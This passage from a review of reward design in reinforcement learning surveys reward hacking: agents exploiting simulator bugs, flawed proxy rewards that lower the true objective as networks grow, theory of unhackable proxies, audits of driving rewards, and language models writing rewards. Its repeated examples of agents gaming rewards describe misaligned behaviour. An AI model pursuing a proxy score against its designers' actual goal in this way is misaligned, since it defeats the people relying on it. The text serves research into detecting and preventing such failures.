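The fault was not visible in the training statistics. The robot with the twisted waist fell less often than the corrected version (2.8% of cases, compared with 5.3%) and earned more reward. Bora fixed the fault by rewarding the robot for matching a target waist angle. Bora is the sole author and trained only one simulated robot, but the example shows why a designer has to watch how the robot moves as well as check the statistics.

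Leaving a term out of a reward can also change the whole task. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) cites an earlier experiment in which simulated agents played hide-and-seek. Without a penalty for leaving the play area, the hiders learned to run away from the seekers endlessly. Adding the penalty prevented this.

### Exploited simulator errors

Sometimes the reward describes the task well enough but the simulation is flawed. Krakovna and colleagues cite a simulated walker that learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. Pan and colleagues rewarded an agent in the Atari game Riverraid for keeping its plane alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game continued, so nothing could hit it.

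The reward in HalfCheetah, a standard test with a simulated two-legged runner, is forward speed minus a penalty for effort. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a better optimiser that learned to cartwheel, outscoring earlier methods by so much that it broke the simulator.

None of these accounts describes a fix. The obvious fix is to correct the simulator's physics. Varying friction and mass, as the humanoid teams do, should also make it harder to exploit errors that depend on exact conditions. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is a false assumption about the world, which designers can also make outside a simulator. For example, a system that directs real traffic might find a security hole its designers never considered.

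### What a list of failures cannot show

By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 examples of these failures from earlier lists and other researchers. The list shows that the failures happen but not how often, because nobody counts the rewards that worked.

The selection also favours striking cases. Krakovna's original description of the list, quoted by the games site Kotaku, says it covers behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". Popov and colleagues mention the flipped brick in the same sentence as another failure of the same reward, in which the arm grips the brick awkwardly and then can't stack it, but the second failure is less striking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) finds that most of Krakovna's examples come from rewards that are too high for some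 behaviour. A reward that is too low for good behaviour usually just produces a mediocre robot, which few people would think to report.

Details also change when failures are retold. Popov and colleagues describe the flipped brick as an error in the grasping reward, while Krakovna and colleagues describe it as a poor definition of stacking. Krakovna and colleagues also describe the CoastRunners targets as a shaping reward given to the agent, although the points were the game's own score. These differences matter to anyone using the list to decide which cause is most common.

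### Nine flawed rewards and stronger learners

In a controlled test, Pan and colleagues chose a *true reward* for each of several tasks, wrote a flawed *proxy* to train agents on, and measured how the agents did on both. This let them see what happened as the learner became stronger while the flaw stayed the same.

The experiments used four simulated settings. In the traffic setting, the agent controlled a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In the COVID setting, it tightened or loosened social-distancing rules for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the glucose setting, it gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth setting was the Atari game Riverraid. The nine proxies had three kinds of error. *Misweighting* means the proxy has the right terms but the wrong weights. An *ontological* error means it uses different quantities to represent the goal, and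 a *scope* error means it measures only part of the area or time that matters.

| Setting | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of error | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | Misweighting | No fall |
| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | Misweighting | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Ontological | Abrupt fall |
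| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Abrupt fall |
| COVID | Health cost too small | Misweighting | No fall |
| COVID | Political cost ignored | Ontological | Abrupt fall |
| Riverraid | Penalty for jerky movement too small | Misweighting | No fall |
| Riverraid | Survival without shooting in place of score | Ontological | No fall |
| Glucose | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Ontological | Fall, not abrupt |

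The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of them it fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size. It fell with three of the four ontological proxies but only one of the four misweighted ones. There are too few cases for a firm conclusion, but on this evidence choosing the wrong quantity may be more dangerous than choosing the wrong weight.

The merging task shows how an abrupt fall happens. Cars on a ramp have to join a highway, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway slightly, while larger ones stopped the self-driving car on the ramp. Suppose (with invented numbers) that all 20 cars travel at 27 metres per second if the last one merges, and that the other 19 travel at 30 if it stays on the ramp. Stopping that car raises the average speed from 27 to 28.5. But the passengers on the ramp never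 get to work, so the average commute becomes much longer.

Pan and colleagues varied network size most widely, changing the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the setting. A larger network doesn't always make a stronger agent, so they also tried other kinds of strength:

- **Training time.** In Riverraid, longer training on the misweighted proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The table lists this proxy as harmless because it covers only network size.
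- **Action resolution.** In traffic, they rounded the agent's acceleration commands to coarser or finer steps. Finer control left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward.
- **Quality of information.** In the COVID setting, more testing gave the agent a better picture of infections. Its proxy reward stayed similar, and its true reward fell slightly.

A bad proxy can still correlate with the true reward, so checking for correlation may not catch it. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation early in training and again at the policy with the highest proxy reward. In most of the harmful cases, it was clearly positive at both points. They also tested automatic detectors that compared each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

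Pan and colleagues built the proxies to be wrong, so five out of nine doesn't estimate how often real rewards fail. The result also depends on what they called the true reward. In the COVID setting, the larger network acted earlier and kept both hospital use and restrictions low on average, but this counts as a failure because early restrictions are unpopular. In the glucose setting, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and the true reward was the cost to a patient with little money. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later used the same simulator with health as the true objective and cost as the flawed proxy.

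A flawed reward can also cause no trouble until the learner comes across the flaw by chance. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) added a deliberate loophole to a task in which a simulated arm reaches for a target. The arm earned an extra 50 points if its tip stayed in a small region for 15 steps in a row. Random movements almost never triggered the bonus, but the target moved between episodes, and once it landed inside the region, the standard algorithm TD3 consistently found the loophole.

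### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse and colleagues asked which proxy rewards are safe no matter how the learner improves. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. Otherwise, the two rewards are *unhackable*.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point, but the proxy rewards only the attic. Compare two policies:

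| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |

The first policy scores higher under the proxy, but the owner prefers the second, so the pair of rewards is hackable. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom is safe if the robot can only clean a room or leave it uncleaned. The proxy gives no points for the kitchen, but the kitchen can never outweigh a difference in the other rooms.

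That safety disappears when the robot can clean each room with some probability. Suppose it cleans each room half the time, for a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1.5. If it then cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and the kitchen with probability 0.2, the proxy return rises to 1.1 and the true return falls to 1.3. The robot can now make a small gain in the attic and a larger loss in the kitchen without giving up the kitchen entirely.

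The general theorem rests on the same idea. A policy's return is a sum over all states and actions:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. The return is linear in these visit counts, so each reward function has the same direction of steepest increase everywhere. If two rewards have different directions, some small change in the visit counts raises one return and lowers the other. So if the learner can make small changes in every direction, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. A positive multiple of the true reward ranks policies this way, as does the true reward with potential-based shaping added, but a proxy that leaves something out does not.

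Restricting the learner to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because both sets still allow small changes in every direction. Skalse and colleagues proved that useful unhackable proxies do exist when the learner chooses from a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects that result by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. It also extends the impossibility theorem to simulators. If a simulator and the real world rank policies differently at all, then with enough freedom to vary the policy, some change improves results in one and worsens them in the other. For simulators, even a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee safety.

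Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. One pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never encounter either of them. The definition also counts harmless disagreements. For example, a dishwashing robot whose reward leaves out climate change is hackable because it could solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't mean that training will go wrong.

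### Replies and repairs

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that designers choose a proxy because it matches their goal for the behaviour they have in mind. For example, average speed is a sensible measure of traffic flow when everyone drives normally. The paper therefore defines a proxy by its correlation with the true reward under a *base policy*, such as a model of ordinary driving. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy.

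This definition leads to a guarantee. Let $r$ be the correlation between the rewards under the base policy, and measure gains over that policy in standard deviations of each reward. Then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{1-r^2}\;D\Big)$$

where $D$ is the square root of the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's visits to states and actions have moved from the base policy's. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.9 at distance 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. A larger proxy gain of 1.5 at distance 3 guarantees nothing, because the bound is −0.375.

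Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalised the agent for moving away from the base policy. In the traffic, COVID and glucose settings, penalising changes in which states the agent visited gave higher true rewards than penalising changes in its actions alone. The method needs a reasonably good base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on their definition by training against a set of plausible proxies that correlate with the true reward, so that the agent relies less on the errors of any one proxy.

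*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that some reward errors barely affect training and others speed it up, so not every error needs correcting. A learner can get stuck for a long time on behaviour that earns a mediocre reward, and scoring that behaviour too low can push the learner towards something better. A smaller grasping reward would plausibly have helped the arm that kept hold of its brick.

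Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether a designer can repair a flawed reward without starting again. They keep the hand-written reward and train a network to add a correction to it. In each round, they train a policy on the current reward and compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, which can be mediocre. When the reward scores the rejected behaviour above the preferred one, the method mainly lowers the rejected behaviour's score, since most known failures come from rewarding something too highly.

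They tested this in the traffic, COVID and glucose settings, and in a small grid world where an agent waters tomatoes. The repaired rewards needed fewer comparisons than rewards learned from scratch, and the resulting policies outperformed the reference policy in all four settings. In traffic, the advantage over the other methods was not statistically significant. The comparisons came from the known true reward with random noise added, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with real people. Longer training on the repaired rewards maintained or improved performance in the traffic and COVID settings, but eventually made the patient's treatment worse in the glucose setting.

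## Audits of published rewards and observation of designers at work

Collections of failures leave out the rewards that nobody complained about. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) instead examined ordinary published rewards, using 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. The papers were published between 2017 and 2020 and included every one the team could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning conferences and journals. The team studied ten of them more closely and asked the researchers for details missing from the papers.

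### Eight checks on a driving reward

Knox and colleagues devised eight "sanity checks" for reward functions, most of which need only pencil and paper. A reward that fails any of the first four has a fault, while failing one of the last four is a warning sign.

| Check | What to look for | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no argument that they are harmless | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping, 2 arguably |
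| Order of preference | A worse trip with a higher return than a better one | 7 of 9 scored a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | A higher crash rate than people would accept | All 9 allowed more crashes than a drunk teenager has |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad habits in trained policies that the reward encourages | No catastrophic cases, one mild one |
| Missing outcomes | Something people care about, such as passenger comfort, that no term measures | Not counted |
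| Redundant terms | Two terms that measure the same thing, such as collisions and repair costs | Not counted |
| Trial and error | Weights tuned by watching what agents learn | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | No statement of the reward, discount factor, time step or what ends an episode | 9 of 10 left something out |

The 13 papers with clear shaping rewarded or penalised things like distance from the centre of the lane, changing lanes, turning the wheel and overtaking. These terms usually match good driving but can conflict with it. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a swerving driver. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, eight used shaping, and none of those eight separated it from the goal or discussed policy invariance. One did report that its racing cars missed the best line partly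 because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

Deciding what counts as shaping takes judgement, because these papers rarely state a goal separately from the reward. One of the two arguable cases rewarded driving in the right-hand lane when it was free. Some US states require this by law, so in those states the reward term would describe part of the goal.

To check whether rewards matched people's preferences, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards they could test gave the crash a higher return. One of the seven was the reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, which gives about 1 point per metre of progress. They estimated that a completed one-kilometre trip earns 1,003 points, a trip that ends in a crash halfway earns 501,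 and staying parked earns 0. The penalty for wrecking the car is only 0.00002 points, so almost the only deterrent is losing the reward for the rest of the trip.

The CARLA reward gives a completed trip twice as much as a crash halfway, so it doesn't necessarily train cars to crash. But setting off has a higher expected return than staying parked, even when a crash halfway is certain.

### How many trips offset a crash

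The other two rewards did score staying parked above a certain crash. For these, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before driving became no better than staying put. If $p$ is the share of trips that succeed, the break-even point is where

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

and each $G$ is the return for that outcome.

One of these rewards trains a car to cross an intersection. It takes away 0.01 points every fifth of a second, takes away 10 for a collision, and gives 1 for reaching the far side. Knox and colleagues assumed that a crossing takes four seconds, or 20 steps. The three returns are then:

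- **Success:** 1 − 0.2 = 0.8
- **Crash halfway:** −10 − 0.1 = −10.1
- **Waiting until the 20-second time limit:** −1

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{-1-(-10.1)}{0.8-(-10.1)} = \frac{9.1}{10.9} \approx 0.835$$

At that success rate the car completes about five crossings for every crash, and at any higher rate driving earns more reward than waiting on average. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so the break-even point is one crash every 0.11 kilometres. For the other reward, for driving among pedestrians, the break-even point is one crash every 1.02 kilometres.

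Knox and colleagues compared these figures with police-reported crashes in the United States. They took the rate for drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group with the most crashes per kilometre, and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate for a drunk driver of that age. The pedestrian reward, the stricter of the two, would still favour driving over not driving with a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. This implies that the drunk teenager drives roughly 2,000 kilometres between crashes.

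The estimates rest on guesses about speeds and trip lengths, and they ignore discounting, which nearly all the papers used. But with a 2,000-fold gap, the estimates could be far off without changing the conclusion. For example, if waiting at the intersection carried no penalty, the reward would break even at about 13 crossings per crash instead of five.

The intersection reward would need a crash penalty of about 180,000 points, instead of 10, for the best-scoring driving to be as safe as the drunk teenager's. With that penalty, a car that still crashed often would score best by never moving, much as GT Sophy pulled over when its collision penalties were very large. Knox and colleagues anticipated this objection and suggest setting the final penalty by the risk that people would accept, but starting training with a smaller one that rises as the car improves. Hwangbo and colleagues raised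 the penalties for their walking robot in a similar way.

Knox and colleagues also tried to write better terms for driving and ran into new problems. A natural measure of progress is the share of the route completed, but a taxi that always stops halfway would then earn as much on average as one that finishes half its trips and cancels the others before setting off. They would much prefer the taxi that cancels. To avoid arbitrary weights, they suggest expressing every outcome in money. Some of the prices already exist. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, a figure used to price small changes in the risk of death.

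The audit covers one application, and one of its nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. A smaller check in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found related faults in the walking and crawling rewards of HumanoidBench, a standard set of test tasks for simulated humanoids. Nine of 67 trained policies earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, but two of the researchers rated videos of them and judged all nine unnatural. The team then wrote two policies by hand to see whether the training method was at fault. These earned about as much reward, one by hopping while facing backwards and the other by rocking in place.

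### The textbook rule and a reply to it

The check for shaping is based on a rule in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, that a reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". They recommend putting any knowledge of how to behave into the learner's initial policy or its initial estimates of future reward. This can work because, as Wiewiora showed, a potential-based shaping reward is equivalent for many learners to a change in those initial estimates.

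Barto also co-wrote *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), which argues that an artificial learner with limited time may do better with a reward that differs from the goal. The argument draws on an analogy with animals. Evolution selects for reproductive success, but animals also find food, play and exploration rewarding in themselves. These rewards presumably helped their ancestors reproduce, although none of them measures reproduction.

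They tested this in a simulated world called Hungry-Thirsty. An agent moves around a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can't eat while thirsty. After a drink, it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger, so drinking matters only because it allows the agent to eat.

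Singh and colleagues trained agents for 75,000 steps on each of 3,240 rewards. Each reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The best reward gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, 1 when it was only thirsty, and 0.5 when it was neither. Agents trained on it spent more time without hunger than agents trained on any reward that depended only on hunger.

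Every reward that beat those based only on hunger also penalised thirst, but the penalty had to be small. The best difference in reward between being both hungry and thirsty and being only hungry was 0.04, and only a narrow range around that value helped. Some other rewards made it so attractive not to be thirsty that agents drank far more and ate less.

Singh and colleagues still followed the textbook rule when judging the agents, scoring each one by its time without hunger. Their result concerns the reward used for training. An agent with unlimited experience would discover that it has to drink to eat, and a small penalty for thirst helps a slower learner discover this.

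### Rewards fitted to one learner

Most designers find their rewards by trying them on a learner. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experienced practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The paper also tests how this affects the reward. It calls a reward *overfitted* if the reward works well with the algorithm and settings used to design it but does worse than some other reward across a wider range of learners. The term comes from statistics, where a model overfits if it matches its training data too closely and predicts new data badly.

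Booth and colleagues used a version of Hungry-Thirsty with 200-step episodes. They built reward functions by giving each of the four states one of nine values, and excluded those that plainly favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated returns, and ranked the reward functions by how many steps the agents spent without hunger during training. Then they changed one setting and ranked the reward functions again.

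They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of reward pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings −1, and unrelated rankings about 0. For four algorithms, three of which use neural networks and take longer to train, they compared a smaller set of 107 rewards.

| Rankings compared | Number of rewards | Kendall's tau |
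|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

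The learning rate controls how much each new experience changes the estimates. A tau of 0.07 means that, ties aside, a reward that beats another with a discount factor of 0.99 has only about a 54% chance of beating it with a discount factor of 0.8.

One reward gave 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained on it spent about 94,000 of 400,000 steps without hunger when the discount factor was 0.8, but about 13,000 when it was 0.99. These averages come from 1,000 further runs, which Booth and colleagues did to check that the difference was not due to chance.

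Chance explains some of the disagreement, because most of the scores average only ten runs. One reward scored about 232,000 with DDQN and 107 with A2C in the original runs. When Booth and colleagues ran it 30 more times, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was still large, but picking the most extreme case had exaggerated it. This noise also pulls tau towards zero, so the true rankings probably agree somewhat more than the table suggests.

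The plain task metric did well in some of these tests. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards gave 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise, with no shaping.

Overfitting also makes it hard to compare algorithms fairly. Researchers often test a new component by removing it and seeing whether the agent gets worse. If they tuned the reward with the component in place, the agent may get worse only because the reward doesn't suit the changed agent. Seo and colleagues, for example, had to change their humanoid's reward when they switched from PPO to FastTD3.

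### Thirty designers at work

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design rewards for Hungry-Thirsty. All had used reinforcement learning in research, worked on its methods or passed an in-depth course on it. They had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings while thinking aloud. Each received $40, plus $10 if their agent was among the ten best.

Every available algorithm could learn the task from the metric alone, but 29 of the 30 participants added shaping. They tried about four rewards each on average, and only two kept their first.

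Booth and colleagues tested whether each reward described the task correctly by computing the best policy for it and checking whether that policy did as well as the best policy for the plain metric. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. Only 14 also passed when food and water were in opposite corners. Participants had to write a reward that worked for any layout, so the other 16 rewards (53%) failed to encode the task.

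The recordings suggest that a main cause was how participants chose reward values. Most (83%) based them on how good it was to be in each state, and only 30% remarked that the agent collects a reward at every step and that these rewards add up.

One participant, P25, reasoned that it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, that it was worst to be both, and that avoiding thirst was better than avoiding hunger. P25's reward was:

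| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry only | 0.3 |
| Thirsty only | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

This reward ranks single moments reasonably, but the best policy under it is to stay at the water and drink forever, so the agent never eats.

A rough calculation shows why. Most participants, including P25, used a grid of 4 by 4 squares, where walls can put the food up to nine steps from the water. If we ignore discounting and assume that an agent that keeps drinking doesn't get thirsty, staying at the water earns 0.3 per step, while eating earns 1, which is 0.7 more. But an agent that is eating has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and then it must walk nine steps back at −1 per step. Compared with staying at the water, that walk loses 9 × 1.3 = 11.7 points. The risk of having to make it therefore loses an average of 1.17 points per step,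 more than the 0.7 gained by eating.

Another participant, P23, said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, yet P23's own reward gave 0.5 for that state. This reward worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but when they were in opposite corners, the best policy was again to stay at the water. The simulated arm that held on to its brick instead of stacking it had the same kind of reward. Earlier research had found that non-experts who train an agent by hand also use rewards to judge the present moment.

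Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easier layouts. They retrained agents on all of each person's rewards with standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. For 15 of the 22 participants (68%), at least one discarded reward clearly beat the submitted one with at least one algorithm. P20, for instance, tried a reward that scored about 138,000 with DDQN and then submitted one that scored about 1,000.

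The 68% includes much milder cases than P20's. A discarded reward counted as better if it gained 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, an average of four steps per 200-step episode. Meeting that threshold with any one of three algorithms was enough, and each discarded reward was another chance to meet it, so participants who tried many rewards were more likely to be counted as overfitting.

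The participants may not be typical of engineers. All but one were students, seven of them undergraduates, and they had an hour, while teams spend days or months on a robot. Their bonus depended on how well the agent performed, so a participant could sensibly submit a flawed reward that happened to train a good agent. On the other hand, they had only four numbers to set and an exact measure of success, two advantages that most engineers lack.

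Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. Knox and colleagues similarly ask designers to write down the goal and the shaping separately and to report the results for both. Separating the two would settle much of the disagreement between the textbook rule and the work of Singh, Lewis and Barto. Designers could change the training reward to suit the learner, as long as they kept the stated goal fixed and used it to judge which policy is better. Sutton and Barto themselves add an exploration bonus to the reward of one of their textbook agents.

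### Checking a reward against people's preferences

A designer can catch some errors before training anything by comparing the reward's ranking of a few example behaviours with a person's ranking. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this into a score called the *trajectory alignment coefficient*. A trajectory is a record of what an agent did in one episode. An expert says which of two trajectories is better, for many pairs, and the software checks which one has the higher return under the proposed reward. The score is

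$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs on which the expert and the reward agree and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. $X$ counts pairs that only the reward scores as ties, and $Y$ counts pairs that only the expert does. This is a version of Kendall's tau, so 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement. Potential-based shaping doesn't affect the score if the trajectories in each pair start in the same way and run on without end.

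Muslimani and colleagues give an example from driving. The reward is 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes the other 10% has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rank it below. The three outcomes and this policy make six pairs, and the reward's ranking matches most people's on five of them, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

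The example also shows a weakness of the score, which is that it counts every disagreement equally. The disagreement here is over whether a car should drive with a 10% chance of crashing, but a designer who saw only 0.67 might think the reward was fairly good. The score also covers only the behaviours in the comparison set, so it can miss a loophole that none of them uses. Muslimani and colleagues recommend including trajectories that differ widely, such as those from agents partly trained on different rewards.

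They tested the coefficient on 11 practitioners, who had to choose the better of two rewards for Hungry-Thirsty. Many of the rewards came from the people in Booth and colleagues' study. All the participants could see a ranking of 12 trajectories, with video clips. Without the coefficient, participants picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, and about half did no better than guessing. With it, they were right 93% of the time, and 95% when they also saw a chart of the two rankings. Participants also rated the work as less demanding when they had the coefficient. Their average time fell from about 11 minutes to under 6 with the coefficient alone, but the difference was not statistically significant, and these times don't include the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

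The study tested the coefficient under easy conditions. Muslimani and colleagues generated the ranking from the task metric, so it contained none of a real expert's mistakes or inconsistencies. Participants also only had to choose between two finished rewards.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* gave 11 practitioners a harder task: tuning the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simple game in which a craft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of them. Everyone also saw the return that their current weights gave each clip, but only six saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five.

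The averages are very uncertain because the groups were so small, and both fell well short of the result with the game's own reward, with which the craft landed every time. Participants who saw the coefficient adjusted their weights only slightly less often than the others, 44 times on average compared with 50, but they reported a workload about 30% lower.

The same researchers then had software choose the weights by maximising a smooth version of the coefficient over all 148 comparisons. The resulting agents landed on the pad 70% of the time, about as often as the agents of participants who had seen the coefficient.

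The number of comparisons a designer needs depends on the task. In Hungry-Thirsty, Muslimani and colleagues found that 12 well-chosen trajectories gave nearly the same scores as 1,200. In Gran Turismo, Ma and colleagues collected 400 preferences and found that the coefficient predicted which rewards would train better agents only when the set of preferences was large enough. In their main experiments, they had collected only ten preferences per round for at most four rounds, so they concluded that screening rewards with the coefficient had probably helped very little.

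A reward can also match the expert's comparisons without producing everything the designer hoped for. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* used 118 comparisons to learn a reward for aggressive driving in Gran Turismo 7. The learned reward cut the collision penalty almost to zero and raised the weight on overtaking from 0.5 to 2.7. Agents trained on it hit other cars and left the track more often than agents trained on the default reward, but they did not finish in significantly better positions.

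## Experiments in which AI models write or supply the reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto could find the best reward for Hungry-Thirsty by brute force, because each candidate was only four numbers. A robot's reward is a piece of code, and nobody can try every possible program. Since 2023, researchers have had language models write candidate rewards, while software trains a policy on each one and compares the results. In other experiments, a neural network computes the reward from images of the robot, replacing the reward code.

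Both approaches give AI models work that human reward designers otherwise do. They therefore partly test which of the mistakes documented by Knox, Booth and their colleagues come from the human designer and which come from the task of specifying a reward.

### The automated loop

Most of these systems follow the pattern of Eureka, a program from 2023. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* documents one round of Eureka on a button-pressing task from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm exercises.

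1. A language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code. It writes eight reward functions, each a weighted sum of terms such as reaching the button, pressing it and staying centred on it.
2. Software checks that each function runs, then trains one policy on each with PPO for a million steps.
3. Software measures how often each policy presses the button. The best reward gives a policy that succeeds 89% of the time, and the worst gives one that never does.
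4. The language model reads the best reward again, with a record of how each term's value changed during training, and revises it. The revised reward is the starting point for the next round.

Five such rounds train 40 policies, whereas Booth and colleagues' participants each tried about four rewards in their hour. But the loop depends on the task metric to choose which reward to keep, and that metric is easy to write for a button.

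### Racing without a task metric

Sportsmanship has no such metric, as Sony AI's engineers found when they trained GT Sophy. Ma and colleagues built a version of the loop for Gran Turismo 7 that doesn't use one. They gave the language model GPT-4o a list of the variables that describe the cars and the track, and a one-sentence instruction to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship".

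In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions, and a filter based on the trajectory alignment coefficient kept five, though the filter probably helped little. The researchers trained an agent on each of the five and used GPT-4.1, which accepts images as well as text, to compare every pair of agents. GPT-4.1 received up to three minutes of driving in 15-second clips, both as video frames and as raw data such as positions and speeds, and described how the two cars differed in each clip. A language model then read the descriptions and picked the better driver. A Bradley–Terry model turned the ten choices into a ranking, and one of the researchers watched the top-ranked agent drive and wrote comments for the next round.

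The team ran the whole process ten times and trained agents on each final reward for as long as GT Sophy had trained. In the test, an agent started last in a four-lap race against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. It counted as finishing last if it spent more time touching other cars or off the course than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

| Version | Runs within the conduct limits | Runs that placed better than GT Sophy | Average distance to the leading car, best run |
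|---|---|---|---|
| Ten rewards per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 243 m |
| One reward per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 269 m |
| Ten rewards per round, no human comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 320 m |
| GT Sophy | – | – | 318 m |
| Human expert | – | – | 549 m |

On the one car and track tested, the best run beat a reward that specialists had refined over years. But a team that ran the system once would have had about a three in ten chance of matching that. Running it ten times and keeping the best driver requires a way to compare drivers, and the system was meant for cases where nobody has a way to do that. The learning algorithm and its settings also came from GT Sophy, so the language model was writing rewards for a learner that people had already tuned for this game.

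A few sentences of comments from a person in each round had the largest effect on behavior. When a language model wrote the comments, seven of the ten runs broke the limits, and the rewards tended to get worse from round to round.

The automatic comparisons were fairly good. Ten people who knew the game judged some of the same pairs from video. They agreed with one another 79% of the time, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4.1's agreement was 71% with only the game's numerical data and 63% with only video. Most of its useful information about the driving therefore came from the numerical data, which a camera on a real road would not supply.

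The rewards look similar to hand-written ones. All 200 that the team analysed had terms for progress, collisions and leaving the track, and 91% penalised jerky driving. More than half rewarded staying near the centre line, the kind of term that Knox and colleagues flagged as unsafe shaping in human-written driving rewards.

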